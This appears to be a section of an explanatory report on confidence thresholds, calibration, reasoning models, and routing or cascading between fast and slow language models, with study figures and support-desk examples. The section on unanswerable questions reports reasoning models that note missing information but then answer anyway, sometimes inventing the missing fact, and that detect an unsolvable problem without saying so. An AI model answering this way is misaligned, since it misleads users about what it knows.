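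Entirely new groups of cases are more dangerous. In Zhou and Wang's simulations, certified thresholds exceeded their limits in at most 1% of trials when the test cases came from the same groups as the labelled cases, but in 9% to 30% when they came from new groups. A few hard groups caused the failures. For a detector of AI-generated images, the threshold never failed when the labelled sample lacked at most one of the three hardest image generators, and always failed when it lacked all three. Setting the threshold by the hardest known group prevented most failures, but in one simulation it cut coverage from 62% to 2%.

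Language has a similar effect. MASSIVE contains the same requests in 52 language varieties, or locales. Brom set a threshold for Jev on English requests, with a target of 95% accuracy on automatic decisions, and applied it to the other 51 locales. Only eight met the target. Jev's calibration error was at most 0.030 in every locale, so a company that monitored only calibration would have seen no problem. In English, 96.2% of the automatic decisions were correct, 1.2 percentage points above the target. The other locales met the target wherever accuracy was at most 1.1 points lower than in English and missed it everywhere else.

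Labelling a sample in every language would not make a company's service equal for all its users. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the decision services of OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity on MASSIVE, with 59 possible answers, in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*. With a cut-off of 0.90, OpenAI's service handled 59% of English requests automatically but only 36% of Swahili ones. The automatic answers were rarely wrong in any language, so the main harm to Swahili speakers would be longer waits for a person.

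Yao and colleagues then fitted a separate threshold for each language, aiming for a 5% error rate. English still had 17 to 19 points more coverage than the average of the other languages. The fitted thresholds also missed the 5% target on new requests about half the time, as point estimates usually do. Learn then Test needed at least 300 labels per language to certify a threshold in more than half of the trials, and it did so for only two of the three services. Translating requests into English first nearly closed the gap at a fixed threshold of 0.90, but English still had higher coverage when every language had to meet the same error target.

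Typing mistakes can make a guarantee fail even when the language stays the same. Brom set thresholds on clean text and then added errors such as swapped letters and missing accents. Jev lost only 0.7 to 2.2 points of accuracy on average, but it missed a 95% guarantee in 9 of 12 noisy conditions. The fine-tuned Laya lost more accuracy and missed the guarantee in 11.

High confidence does not protect an answer from typing errors. Brom searched for the most damaging single typing error in each of 200 Portuguese requests, and that error changed the fine-tuned Laya's answer in 27.5% of them. Most of the answers that changed had a confidence of at least 0.99 before the error. In one English example, spelling "temperature" as "temprature" made the model classify a weather request as a request for music. Adding typing errors to half of the training examples recovered about half of the accuracy lost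 to noise in Portuguese, without measurably reducing accuracy on clean text.

A fine-tuned model may also depend on a feature without the calibration sample revealing that dependence. Brom trained Laya to separate real from fake Portuguese news, and it reached 98% accuracy. Removing the punctuation lowered its accuracy by 34 percentage points. The labelled sample came from the same collection as the training articles, so any threshold fitted to it would have looked safe.

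### When conditions change over time

Brom also simulated streams of 9,000 requests in which something changed partway through. In one, topics missing from Laya's training began to appear. In another, two pairs of answers swapped meanings, as might happen if a company reorganised its support teams. People reviewed every low-confidence case and a random 5% of the automatic decisions. The table shows the share of 500-request windows after the change in which accuracy fell below the promised 95%. It also shows the average cost per request, counting 1 for each review and 10 for each wrong action.

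| Strategy | Below 95%: new topics | Below 95%: swapped answers | Cost: new topics | Cost: swapped answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 94% | 96% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Retrain every 3,000 requests | 83% | 62% | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Retrain when audits show a problem | 86% | 93% | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Recalibrate only | 57% | 38% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Run Learn then Test again in every window | 37% | 21% | 0.67 | 0.77 |

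Rerunning Learn then Test in every window worked best, although it never changed the model. It needed 302 labels per 1,000 requests for the new topics and 572 for the swapped answers, because a stricter threshold sends more cases to people. More than a third of the windows with new topics were still below the target. A threshold based on past cases always lags behind a change, and moving it can't improve the model's knowledge of new topics.

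Brom had preregistered a different prediction, that retraining when audits showed a problem would beat the best alternative from preliminary tests, but it did not. The advantage of re-testing the threshold is an exploratory finding, and that strategy had ranked last in the preliminary tests, which used shorter streams. But it did well again in a later simulation where typing errors rose and fell in a regular cycle. Its accuracy was below the target in about 1% of windows, compared with 51% under recalibration.

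Some changes barely affect accuracy, and retraining in response can make things worse. When the stream switched from Portuguese to English, the fine-tuned Laya's accuracy hardly changed. Retraining it on a fixed schedule cost more than leaving it alone, and accuracy fell below the target in 26% of windows with retraining, compared with 3% without it.

If each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, a company that certifies a threshold every week could average two or three bad thresholds a year.

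The promise should also specify the period it covers, since accuracy can meet a target on average but miss it in some months. For the monthly forecasts described earlier, Brom set thresholds on a year of pooled results from the statistical method, with a target of 70% accuracy. Accuracy was below the target in 33% to 50% of later months. Tracking each confidence band separately kept accuracy above the target in every month, but automated only about half as many decisions.

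### Monitoring with late or missing labels

A support desk learns the correct team only for tickets that a person reads, which are the ones the model was least confident about. Suppose the program files 800 of 1,000 tickets automatically and staff read the other 200, finding that the model's first choice was right for 120 of them. Its accuracy on those 200 tickets is 60%, but their labels contain no information about its accuracy on the other 800.

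The desk therefore needs to audit a random sample of the automatic decisions. If it checks 40 of the 800 and finds 38 right, the estimate for automatic decisions is 95%. Pooling the two groups of labels would give 158 right out of 240, or 66%, which is not the accuracy of either group. Each audited ticket represents twenty automatic ones, so the desk has to count it twenty times when estimating accuracy over all 1,000 tickets, which gives 88%.

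Confusing the two groups also leads to worse thresholds. In Brom's simulations, the strategy that retrained when audits showed a problem chose its new thresholds using recent labels, most of which came from hard cases that people had reviewed. Weighting the labels to account for their chance of being collected helped after the answers had swapped meanings. Choosing the threshold on labels that hadn't been used in retraining helped when new topics appeared.

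Small audits are slow to detect a problem. Auditing 5% of a window of 500 automatic decisions gives 25 labels. If accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, the expected number of errors among them rises only from 1.25 to 2.5. An alarm set to go off at four errors would detect the fall in about 24% of windows, and would give a false alarm in about 3% of windows before the fall. Combining ten windows makes the fall much easier to detect, but by then the program has made 5,000 automatic decisions.

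*Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) describes one way to balance quick adaptation against noisy error estimates. The system saves money by reusing a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one. It still calls the language model for a random share of these questions and checks the stored answer against the new one. It estimates the error rate separately for each level of risk, gives recent checks more weight, and resets its threshold every 100 decisions. Few companies can get labels that quickly, since most need a person to supply them.

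While waiting for labels, a company can track the share of cases it decides automatically, how often the model chooses each answer, the spread of the model's confidence, and the mix of languages and topics. These measures can trigger false alarms and miss real problems. The switch from Portuguese to English in Brom's simulation would have set off any alarm based on language, although it did almost no harm. When the answers swapped meanings, the requests looked exactly as before, and the problem could be detected only with labels. Rerunning a fixed set of labelled cases can detect a change in the vendor's model, but not a change in what customers write.

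The first labels to arrive may not be representative. A team that receives the wrong ticket may send it back within an hour, while a correctly filed ticket may stay open for a week. An accuracy figure based on this week's closed and returned tickets would then be too low, and the desk might tighten its threshold unnecessarily. In other businesses, early figures may be too high, because a wrongly approved invoice may go unnoticed until the annual audit. The company should group decisions by the date the program made them, and wait until nearly all the audited cases from that date have labels before calculating their accuracy. It should also save the threshold with each decision, so that it can match a label that arrives three months later to the settings used at the time.

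## How reasoning changes accuracy and confidence

Changing the threshold doesn't make a model more capable, so a company whose automatic decisions still aren't good enough may try a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Many current language models can work with or without this reasoning, and some let the caller set how long they reason. Switching modes can raise accuracy while making the confidence score unreliable, so a threshold fitted in one mode needs to be tested again in the other.

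### Decisions that need intermediate steps

Reasoning helps most when the answer depends on an intermediate result. To decide whether an order is still within the 30-day return period, for example, a model needs to find two dates and subtract one from the other, and without reasoning it has to do all of that in a single pass. Deciding whether a customer is angry doesn't require an intermediate result.

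In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested both kinds of task on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images. They ran the model with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and also ran a variant its developers had trained to reason.

| Task | Direct answer | Told to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with diagrams (MathVista) | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% |
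| Expert-level exam questions (MMMU-Pro) | 38.1% | 46.0% | 56.6% |
| General knowledge about photographs (OK-VQA) | 55.9% | 52.1% | 56.0% |
| Naming pet breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pet) | 79.3% | 76.2% | 77.2% |

Training to reason added nearly 17 points on mathematics and cost about two on pet breeds, where there is nothing to work out.

The benefit also depends on the model. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade 200 proofs, once with about 2,400 tokens of reasoning and once with about 10,400. Its pass-or-fail verdicts agreed with the reference grades 84% of the time in both cases, but the cost rose from $7.07 to $28.61. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, more reasoning raised agreement from 72% to 84%. Reasoning makes performance worse on some tasks. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tested operations on the individual characters of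 a text, Qwen3.6-27B did better without reasoning when the prompt contained one worked example.

Deciding whether to call a tool can also take several steps of reasoning. If a customer asks an AI agent, "Can I still return this?", the agent has to work out that the answer depends on the delivery date, check whether the conversation already gives it, and only then decide whether to look up the order. "Where is my parcel?" is easier, because the agent can tell from the question alone that it needs a lookup. None of these comparisons includes tool calls, so it is unclear how much reasoning would help with harder decisions like the first.

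Programmers can sometimes remove the steps instead. If ordinary code calculates the number of days since delivery and puts it in the request, the model should be able to answer the question about the return period in a single pass.

### Doubt and commitment

A model's confidence should often change as it reasons, and an increase is a fault only if accuracy doesn't rise to match. *CALIBER* (2026), a method for training models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning, treats the two as different quantities. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how likely it is to answer correctly. Afterwards it has a particular answer to assess, and a run that found a decisive detail deserves more confidence than one that didn't.

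Writing out reasoning steps can make a model's stated confidence more accurate by bringing up doubts and alternatives. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) interrupted a model at many points in its reasoning and asked for its answer and confidence each time. In one example, the model always answered Cleisthenes, an Athenian statesman. Its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him.

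But writing out the steps can also make a model less likely to abandon the answer it first favours. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) describes this with a simple model of the process, in which the opening words of the reasoning favour one answer. Each later word depends on the words before it, so the reasoning becomes increasingly likely to keep supporting that answer. Confidence rises as the argument grows more consistent, even though the opening words already determined whether the answer would be right.

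Suppose a vague support ticket belongs to billing, and a model's reasoning starts by favoring billing in 60% of runs and account access in the rest. If the model always ends with the category it started with, it may be wrong in 40% of runs, each time assigning a probability of 0.99 to the wrong answer.

Real models do change their answers as they reason, and Hiremath and Hiremath's own data only weakly support the theory. They used 47 trick questions and mainly one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They report that its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning, but also that its average confidence was more than 25 points above its accuracy at every reasoning length. The two results can't both describe the same answers, because ECE is never smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy.

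### Option probabilities after reasoning

Token probabilities give much better evidence of commitment. Welch and colleagues compared the probability of the answer's tokens with agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one. They measured how well each confidence score ranked right answers above wrong ones, using a ratio that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one.

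| Task | Token probability, direct | Token probability, told to reason | Agreement, direct | Agreement, told to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| OK-VQA | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

The token probability was the better guide on all four tasks without reasoning, but the worse one on all four with reasoning. For the variant trained to reason, the token probability's ratio on MathVista was 0.01, so a threshold on the token probability would have been almost useless there, even though accuracy was nearly 17 points higher.

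The probabilities approach certainty because the answer has usually appeared in the reasoning before the model gives it. To test this, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 OK-VQA questions where the reasoning mentioned the final answer, blanked out every mention, and recalculated the probability of the same answer. The ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 for direct answers. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length doesn't explain the inflated probabilities.

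These were image questions, but text models show a similar pattern. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found that in four models that answered directly, option probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80. In the reasoning models that made these probabilities available, whether the answer was right typically explained less than 1% of the variation in the probabilities.

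Reading a model's probabilities halfway through its reasoning may not help. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked the confidence of gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, on mathematics problems. At most points, confidence was close to either its level without reasoning or its final level, with an abrupt jump between the two, so a developer who stopped the model partway would usually get a number close to one already available. The jump came after 43% to 68% of the reasoning for this model, and often after only 13% to 23% for a Gemma 4 model. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) scores answers by the model's confidence in the tokens of its reasoning, excluding those of the answer itself.

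Agreement between runs avoids the problem because the model reasons from scratch each time. For the vague ticket, ten runs would split about six to four, showing uncertainty that can't be seen in a single run. Welch and colleagues call agreement robust under reasoning. This was true on three of their tasks, but on pet breeds its ratio halved. Measuring agreement also requires the model to write out its reasoning ten times.

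A method that takes less compute is to show the model the question and its own answer, without the reasoning, and ask whether the answer is correct. When Welch and colleagues told the model to reason, the ranking score from this check rose from 0.47 to 0.56 on MathVista but fell from 0.71 to 0.31 on pet breeds.

### Confidence stated in words

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same bases, using six sets of questions. The reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of the 36 comparisons. This main result seems to contradict the findings above, but it concerns stated confidence rather than token probability. The models chose one of ten written levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", and a written level can reflect doubts from the reasoning even when the answer's token probability is close to 1.

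The two models in most of these pairs were trained differently, so reasoning isn't the only difference between them. The exception is Qwen3, which has a thinking mode that users can turn off, but every published figure for that mode is identical to the corresponding figure for another model, QwQ. This is probably a copying error, and it affects six of the 36 comparisons.

In the most informative test, Yoon and colleagues removed parts of the reasoning of a single reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and asked it again for an answer and a confidence level. These are the results on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

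| Reasoning kept | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| All but phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Only the steps that support the final answer | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

With only the supporting steps, the model was slightly more accurate than with no reasoning, but about as badly calibrated. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore seems to come from the alternatives and changes of direction. The hedging phrases also helped, but only with the level of confidence. Without them, the model was overconfident but ranked its answers better.

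Cutting off the reasoning of a model trained to reason may exaggerate the benefit of reasoning, because such a model rarely has to answer without it. But ordinary models also improved when Yoon and colleagues showed them three examples of this style of reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA, for example, fell from 0.150 to 0.029. On a harder set of factual questions, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B still had an ECE of 0.195 with full reasoning, compared with 0.359 without it.

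However, expressions of doubt don't reliably mark wrong answers. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 250 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. In thinking mode, solutions in which the model acknowledged uncertainty were right about as often as its other solutions to the same problem. A program that flagged reasoning containing "maybe" for human review would have caught few extra errors.

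Results from newer models support part of Yoon and colleagues' conclusion. For the GPT-5 family, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured Brier scores of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Some of the improvement over low effort may come from better accuracy, which also lowers the Brier score.

Kumaran had models answer a question and state their confidence before they learned that they could either show the answer to a user or withdraw it. Their stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. The gap was about the same with and without reasoning, and the models included Qwen3 235B in both modes. Stated confidence thus appears to measure, in large part, how likely a model is to stand by its answer. Kumaran studied ranking rather than calibration, so reasoning may still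 bring average confidence closer to accuracy, as Yoon and colleagues found.

### More reasoning

Giving a model more reasoning is different from turning reasoning on. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of more reasoning, using o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high levels. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, going from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' stated confidence by 5.5. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly, while the ECE rose much more.

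Confidence probably rose on both GPQA and SimpleQA. For a model that is overconfident across the scale, the ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so the GPQA figures imply confidence rose by about five points. Calibration improved there because accuracy rose by twice as much. On SimpleQA, the models either knew the fact or didn't, and further reasoning could add to the argument without supplying a missing fact.

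This also explains much of the apparent conflict with the findings of Yoon and colleagues, who mostly compared reasoning with little or no reasoning. When they made models reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" to the end of the reasoning, calibration didn't reliably improve.

Mei and colleagues make the stronger claim that deeper reasoning makes models more confident in their errors. On questions that a model got wrong at every reasoning level, expected calibration error (ECE) rose by seven points for o3-mini and two for Claude. But accuracy on these questions is always zero, so any increase in confidence worsens calibration. If confidence rose more on the questions the models always got right, it would have become better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Averaged over all questions, calibration improved with more reasoning.

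Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, varied the reasoning limit of Gemini 2.5 Flash from zero to 24,576 tokens. The model read 300 statements from United Nations climate reports and guessed whether the scientists had labelled each one low, medium, high or very high confidence. Accuracy was 41.7% without reasoning, rose to 45.0% at best with a short limit, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and was 41.7% again at the maximum. As the limit rose from zero to 384 tokens, the model's overestimate of the scientists' confidence grew from 6% to 21.3%.

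The title suggests a finding about the model's confidence in its own answers, which the study didn't measure. A model can guess "very high" with low confidence that the scientists chose that label. The results do show that extra reasoning can worsen a judgment that depends on knowing the evidence. Lacombe and colleagues also report that web search raised the accuracy of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 48.7% to 89.3%. Some of that gain may have come because the search found the reports themselves, which print the label after each statement.

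More recent work finds that additional reasoning neither helps nor harms much. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models for ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time. With more reasoning, the ranges became wider but didn't contain the true value significantly more often. GPT-5.2's ranges contained the true value only 20% of the time. High effort was also no better than the standard setting in *ConfidenceBench*. These results cover the GPT-5 generation, so a company using a GPT-6 model would need to repeat the comparison.

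### Unanswerable questions

Training a model to reason can make it less likely to abstain when a question has no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, some made by deleting the facts needed to solve a mathematics problem. Two models trained to reason abstained on such questions 24% less, on average, than the ordinary models they came from.

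That effect comes from reasoning training, since the paired models have different weights. To test the effect of length, Kirichenko and colleagues capped the reasoning of one model, s1.1, at limits ranging from 512 to 4,096 tokens. More reasoning raised its accuracy on answerable questions, while its abstention rate on unanswerable ones stayed level or fell, depending on the dataset. Varying the effort setting of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

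The models often wrote that information was missing and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing fact. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but don't report it. A likely cause is training that rewards only correct answers, because a guess then has some chance of earning a reward and "I don't know" has none.

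In newer models, reasoning doesn't always reduce abstention. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tested models on questions about videos that didn't contain the answer. Turning on reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's abstention rate by 4 to 13 percentage points. Reducing Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning made little difference, and in a third comparison, the version trained to reason abstained less than the ordinary one. The effect seems to depend on how the developer trained the model.

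Reasoning can also fail to make a model doubt false information. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gave models sources containing impossible statistics, with reasoning on and off, and measured how much each source influenced the answer. In both modes, the impossible figures had almost the same influence as valid ones on Claude Opus 4.5 and every other model tested.

Given a support ticket such as "It's still not working", a reasoning model may assume that the customer means the login page, reason from that assumption, and choose account access even though the desk offers "cannot tell from the message". Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and non-reasoning models, with little increase in needless abstentions. The desk can try such a prompt on tickets that its staff couldn't classify, and run them with and without reasoning to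 see whether reasoning makes the model guess more often.

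## Routing between fast and reasoning models

Reasoning improves some decisions and only adds cost to others, so a company may want a fast model for most cases and a reasoning model for the rest. It can divide the work with a router or a cascade. A router reads each case and picks a model before any model answers. In a cascade, the fast model answers every case, and the program sends a case to the reasoning model only when the fast model's confidence is below a threshold.

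A cascade has more information for routing, because it has the fast model's answer and probability as well as the request. But every escalated case has to wait for two models, and the company pays for both.

### How a router chooses

For each ticket, a typical router estimates the chance that each model will answer correctly and what the answer will cost. It then picks the model with the highest value of

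q − λc,

where q is the predicted chance of being right, c is the predicted cost, and λ sets how much accuracy the company will give up to save a dollar. Suppose the slow model costs one cent per ticket, the fast model costs almost nothing, and λ is 5. If the router predicts 0.93 for the slow model and 0.85 for the fast one, the slow model wins by 0.88 to 0.85. If it predicts 0.90 for the fast model, the fast model wins.

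The rule depends on accurate predictions, but the difficulty of a request is hard to judge from its text. "Can I still return this?" looks as easy as "Where is my parcel?", but the first requires working with dates. A router that treats all short questions about deliveries as easy will send both to the fast model.

Some information about difficulty is available before a model answers. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained simple classifiers on language models' internal activations, recorded before the models wrote anything, to predict whether their answers would be correct. For several models, the classifiers achieved an AUROC above 0.7. The predictions became less reliable when the models reasoned at length, which is a problem for a router that has to predict whether a reasoning model will succeed. As reasoning let the models solve harder problems, their internal signals also matched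 human ratings of difficulty less closely, so human ratings may be a poor guide for training a router.

### Commercial routers against a coin toss

The simplest baseline for a router is to split requests between two models at random. If a cheap model is right 60% of the time and an expensive one 80%, sending half of the requests to each gives 70% accuracy at the average of the two costs. A router with the same average cost is worth using only if its accuracy is above 70%.

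In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions in areas such as coding, mathematics and office work. None did better than a random mix of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 at the same cost. Microsoft Azure's router was 2.2 percentage points behind the mix in its "quality" setting and 8.4 behind in its "balanced" setting. The worst router, Orca, was 10.5 points behind. vLLM's router came closest, and its 1.0-point deficit could be due to chance, but Wang and colleagues had fitted it to their own training questions. The routers still did no better than the random mix when it was limited to models available to them.

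The routers' choices were only weakly related to question difficulty. On a scale where 1 means that harder questions always go to stronger models and 0 means no relationship, no router scored above 0.20. Most routers sent nearly all questions from the same source to the same model, regardless of difficulty. In five settings, questions that needed longer answers tended to go to cheaper models, even though those questions were usually harder.

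Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to developers measuring routers by accuracy at a given cost. Routers gain little on that measure by escalating the hardest questions, because the strong model will probably fail on them too. A standard formula from educational testing shows why. It gives a model of ability θ a probability of 1/(1 + e^(d − θ)) of correctly answering a question of difficulty d. With abilities of 0 for the weak model and 2 for the strong one, the results are as follows.

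| Difficulty | Weak model right | Strong model right | Gain from escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (easy) | 88% | 98% | 10 points |
| 1 (moderate) | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| 4 (very hard) | 2% | 12% | 10 points |

Decision models show the same pattern. *JEV-as-a-Judge* compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra on judging other models' answers, and measured an item's difficulty by how many of 13 other language models got it wrong. Jev and GPT-6 were almost equally accurate on the items that all 13 got right, and equally poor on those that at least ten got wrong. On those that six to nine got wrong, GPT-6 was ahead by 15.3 points.

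Wang and colleagues propose a different measure that rewards sending harder questions to stronger models. A support desk has less reason to route tickets this way, since it gains nothing by paying more for a wrong answer. If it could recognise tickets that both models would get wrong, it would do better to send them to a person.

Fastino Labs, where Wang and colleagues work, sells the decision model GLiDE, so it has an interest in the subject. But they also built a router that did route by difficulty, and it was no better than the random mix. They argue that routing adds little when the two models are well chosen. The result also agrees with RouterBench, a 2024 study in which no trained router beat random mixing. A company's own requests may be easier to sort than benchmark questions, which it can check by comparing its router with a random mix at the same cost.

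A decision model can serve as the router. In a study by Abbasi and colleagues that Tang and Zheng review, Jev chose models for a coding agent's requests and saved 13.8%. But the saving was simulated using list prices, and the vendor supplied the response times.

### A cascade on 1,000 cases

Suppose the support desk uses a cascade instead. Out of 1,000 tickets, the program accepts the fast model's answers on the 700 where its confidence is high enough, and 96% of those answers are right. The program escalates the other 300 to the slow model, which is right on 85% of them. The fast model would have been right on 60%.

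| | Tickets | Fast model alone: right | Cascade: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 700 | 672 | 672 |
| Escalated | 300 | 180 | 255 |
| All | 1,000 | 852 | 927 |

*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) gives a cascade's accuracy as the fast model's accuracy plus the escalated share times the slow model's advantage on the escalated cases. If a fast model with 85.2% accuracy escalates 30% of cases, and the slow model gets 85% of those right where the fast model would get 60%, the cascade's accuracy is 0.852 + 0.30 × (0.85 − 0.60) = 0.927, or 92.7%.

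The other 28 errors are among the 700 accepted tickets. Neither the slow model nor a person reviews those tickets, so a better slow model can't correct the errors. Even a perfect one would raise the cascade's accuracy only to 97.2%.

The gain also depends on which mistakes the slow model makes. The fast model is wrong on 120 of the escalated tickets. If the slow model corrects only a fifth of these (24), the cascade gets at most 876 tickets right (87.6%). It gets fewer right if the slow model also gets some of the 180 tickets wrong that the fast model had right.

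Using the slow model for every ticket could be more accurate. The cascade beats it only if the fast model is more accurate than the slow one on the accepted tickets. If the slow model would be right on 98% of those 700, it would get 941 of the 1,000 right, against the cascade's 927. The reason to use the cascade would then be its lower cost. If a slow answer costs 50 times as much as a fast one, the cascade costs 32% as much as using the slow model alone.

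That saving disappears when the fast model is too weak for the task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a cascade for judging answers in which the first model, CLM, was barely better than chance. To meet a quality requirement fixed in advance, the cascade had to escalate between 92.3% and 100% of the items. Good calibration doesn't prevent this, since a model that performs near chance should report low confidence.

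### Cascades for judging and labelling

*JEV-as-a-Judge* provides the most thorough test of a cascade. The task was to pick the better of two responses. Jev judged each pair twice, once in each order, and the program averaged the probabilities. If the average was below a threshold, GPT-6 decided without seeing Jev's answer.

| Test | Escalated | Cascade accuracy | GPT-6 alone | Fee compared with GPT-6 alone |
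|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 pairs, from saved answers | 31.5% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 41% |
| 510 of those pairs, run live | 46.5% | 92.5% | 93.1% | 57% |
| 570 pairs from two new sets, run live | 74.2% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 76% |

In the live rerun on 510 pairs, the cascade cut the median time from 2.10 seconds to 0.27, but it cut the 95th percentile only from 4.49 seconds to 4.26, because an escalated pair has to wait for both models. A program with a strict time limit would therefore gain little from the cascade on its slowest cases.

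The two new sets are the strongest evidence, because the researchers fixed the whole procedure before making any calls. Jev was right on only 76.1% of these pairs. The thresholds fitted on 100 labelled pairs from each set were high, at 0.95 and 0.99, so the cascade escalated most pairs, which kept GPT-6's accuracy but saved much less money.

Using Jev's confidence to decide which items to escalate worked better than chance, unlike the choices of the commercial routers. In a larger analysis with a threshold of 0.90, the cascade was right on 90.2% of items, compared with 89.0% for random escalation at the same cost. Replacing GPT-6 in the second stage with GPT-5.6 Sol, an older and cheaper model, raised accuracy to 91.2%, at 17% of the cost of GPT-6 alone. Both figures may be slightly optimistic because the threshold was examined on the same items.

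Cascades for labelling text gave similar savings. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested cascades that used Jev as the first stage and one of three language models as the second, on 15 tasks such as detecting persuasion or political ideology. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the cascade had a median accuracy of 67.4%, compared with 67.8% for Gemini alone, at 56% of the cost. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the cascade was slightly more accurate than Haiku alone (63.9% compared with 62.2%) at 27% of the cost.

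A median over 15 tasks can hide a task where the cascade fails. On the empathy task mentioned earlier, Jev answered 78% of the items with a confidence of at least 0.9, and 62% of those answers were wrong. A cascade with a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted all the answers in that 78%.

### Cascades inside agents

An AI agent makes many small choices during one task, so a cascade can avoid a call to the strong model at each step. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents*, Wu and Lim (2026) let Jev choose the agent's next action and called a strong model when Jev's confidence was low or the step required writing. The agent succeeded on 95 of the 100 tasks in their own benchmark, compared with 88 for the strong model alone, and made 72.7% fewer calls to the strong model.

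A cheap chat model can also serve as the first stage in place of a decision model, answering the easy steps and requesting help with the rest. Wu and Lim tested this setup on their own tasks, where it did worse than Jev, and on 60 tasks from τ²-bench, an outside test in which agents serve customers under a company's rules.

| Agent on τ²-bench | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model only | 90.0% | $0.211 |
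| Jev first, strong model as fallback | 85.0% | $0.057 |
| Cheap chat model that escalates itself | 91.7% | $0.041 |

The two cascades differ by only four tasks, which could be chance, but the results give no reason to prefer the decision model there. Wu and Lim checked the failures and found that none came from choosing the wrong action, so better action choices would not have prevented them.

Jev's confidence would be a poor trigger for escalation when the decision is whether to call a function at all. Jev picked the right function for a request 98.4% of the time, but it was right about whether to call one in only 52 of 100 cases. Its wrong decisions in those cases had an average confidence of 0.778, so many of them would not be escalated at a threshold of 0.7.

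A fast first stage can handle more of the decisions in web browsing. In *Why Generate a Click?* (2026), small added components scored the possible clicks, and a language model wrote out the action only when their confidence was below 0.9. The components decided between 12% and 64% of the steps, depending on the test, and the agent performed about as well as when the language model handled every step.

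### When both models make the same mistake

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined whether a second model corrects the first one's errors. The models rated essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria, and the study compared their ratings with people's. It took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of texts and looked up the verdicts of three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. In 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%, the language model gave the same wrong answer as Jev. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%. Higher-priced models from the same three companies gave the same wrong answer as Jev 94.8% of the time.

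Cascades built from these models therefore saved money without adding much accuracy. When Rao and Callison-Burch chose the thresholds on one half of the data and tested them on the other, no cascade that started with Jev beat the best single judge by more than 1.5 points on average, and most did worse than that judge. But on seven of the nine sets in the full study, a cascade could match the best language model for less than half the cost.

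Some of these shared errors may be due to faulty labels. Where several people had rated a text, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. All the models may also have missed conventions that the raters knew but the written criteria left out. In that case, clearer criteria would help more than a stronger model.

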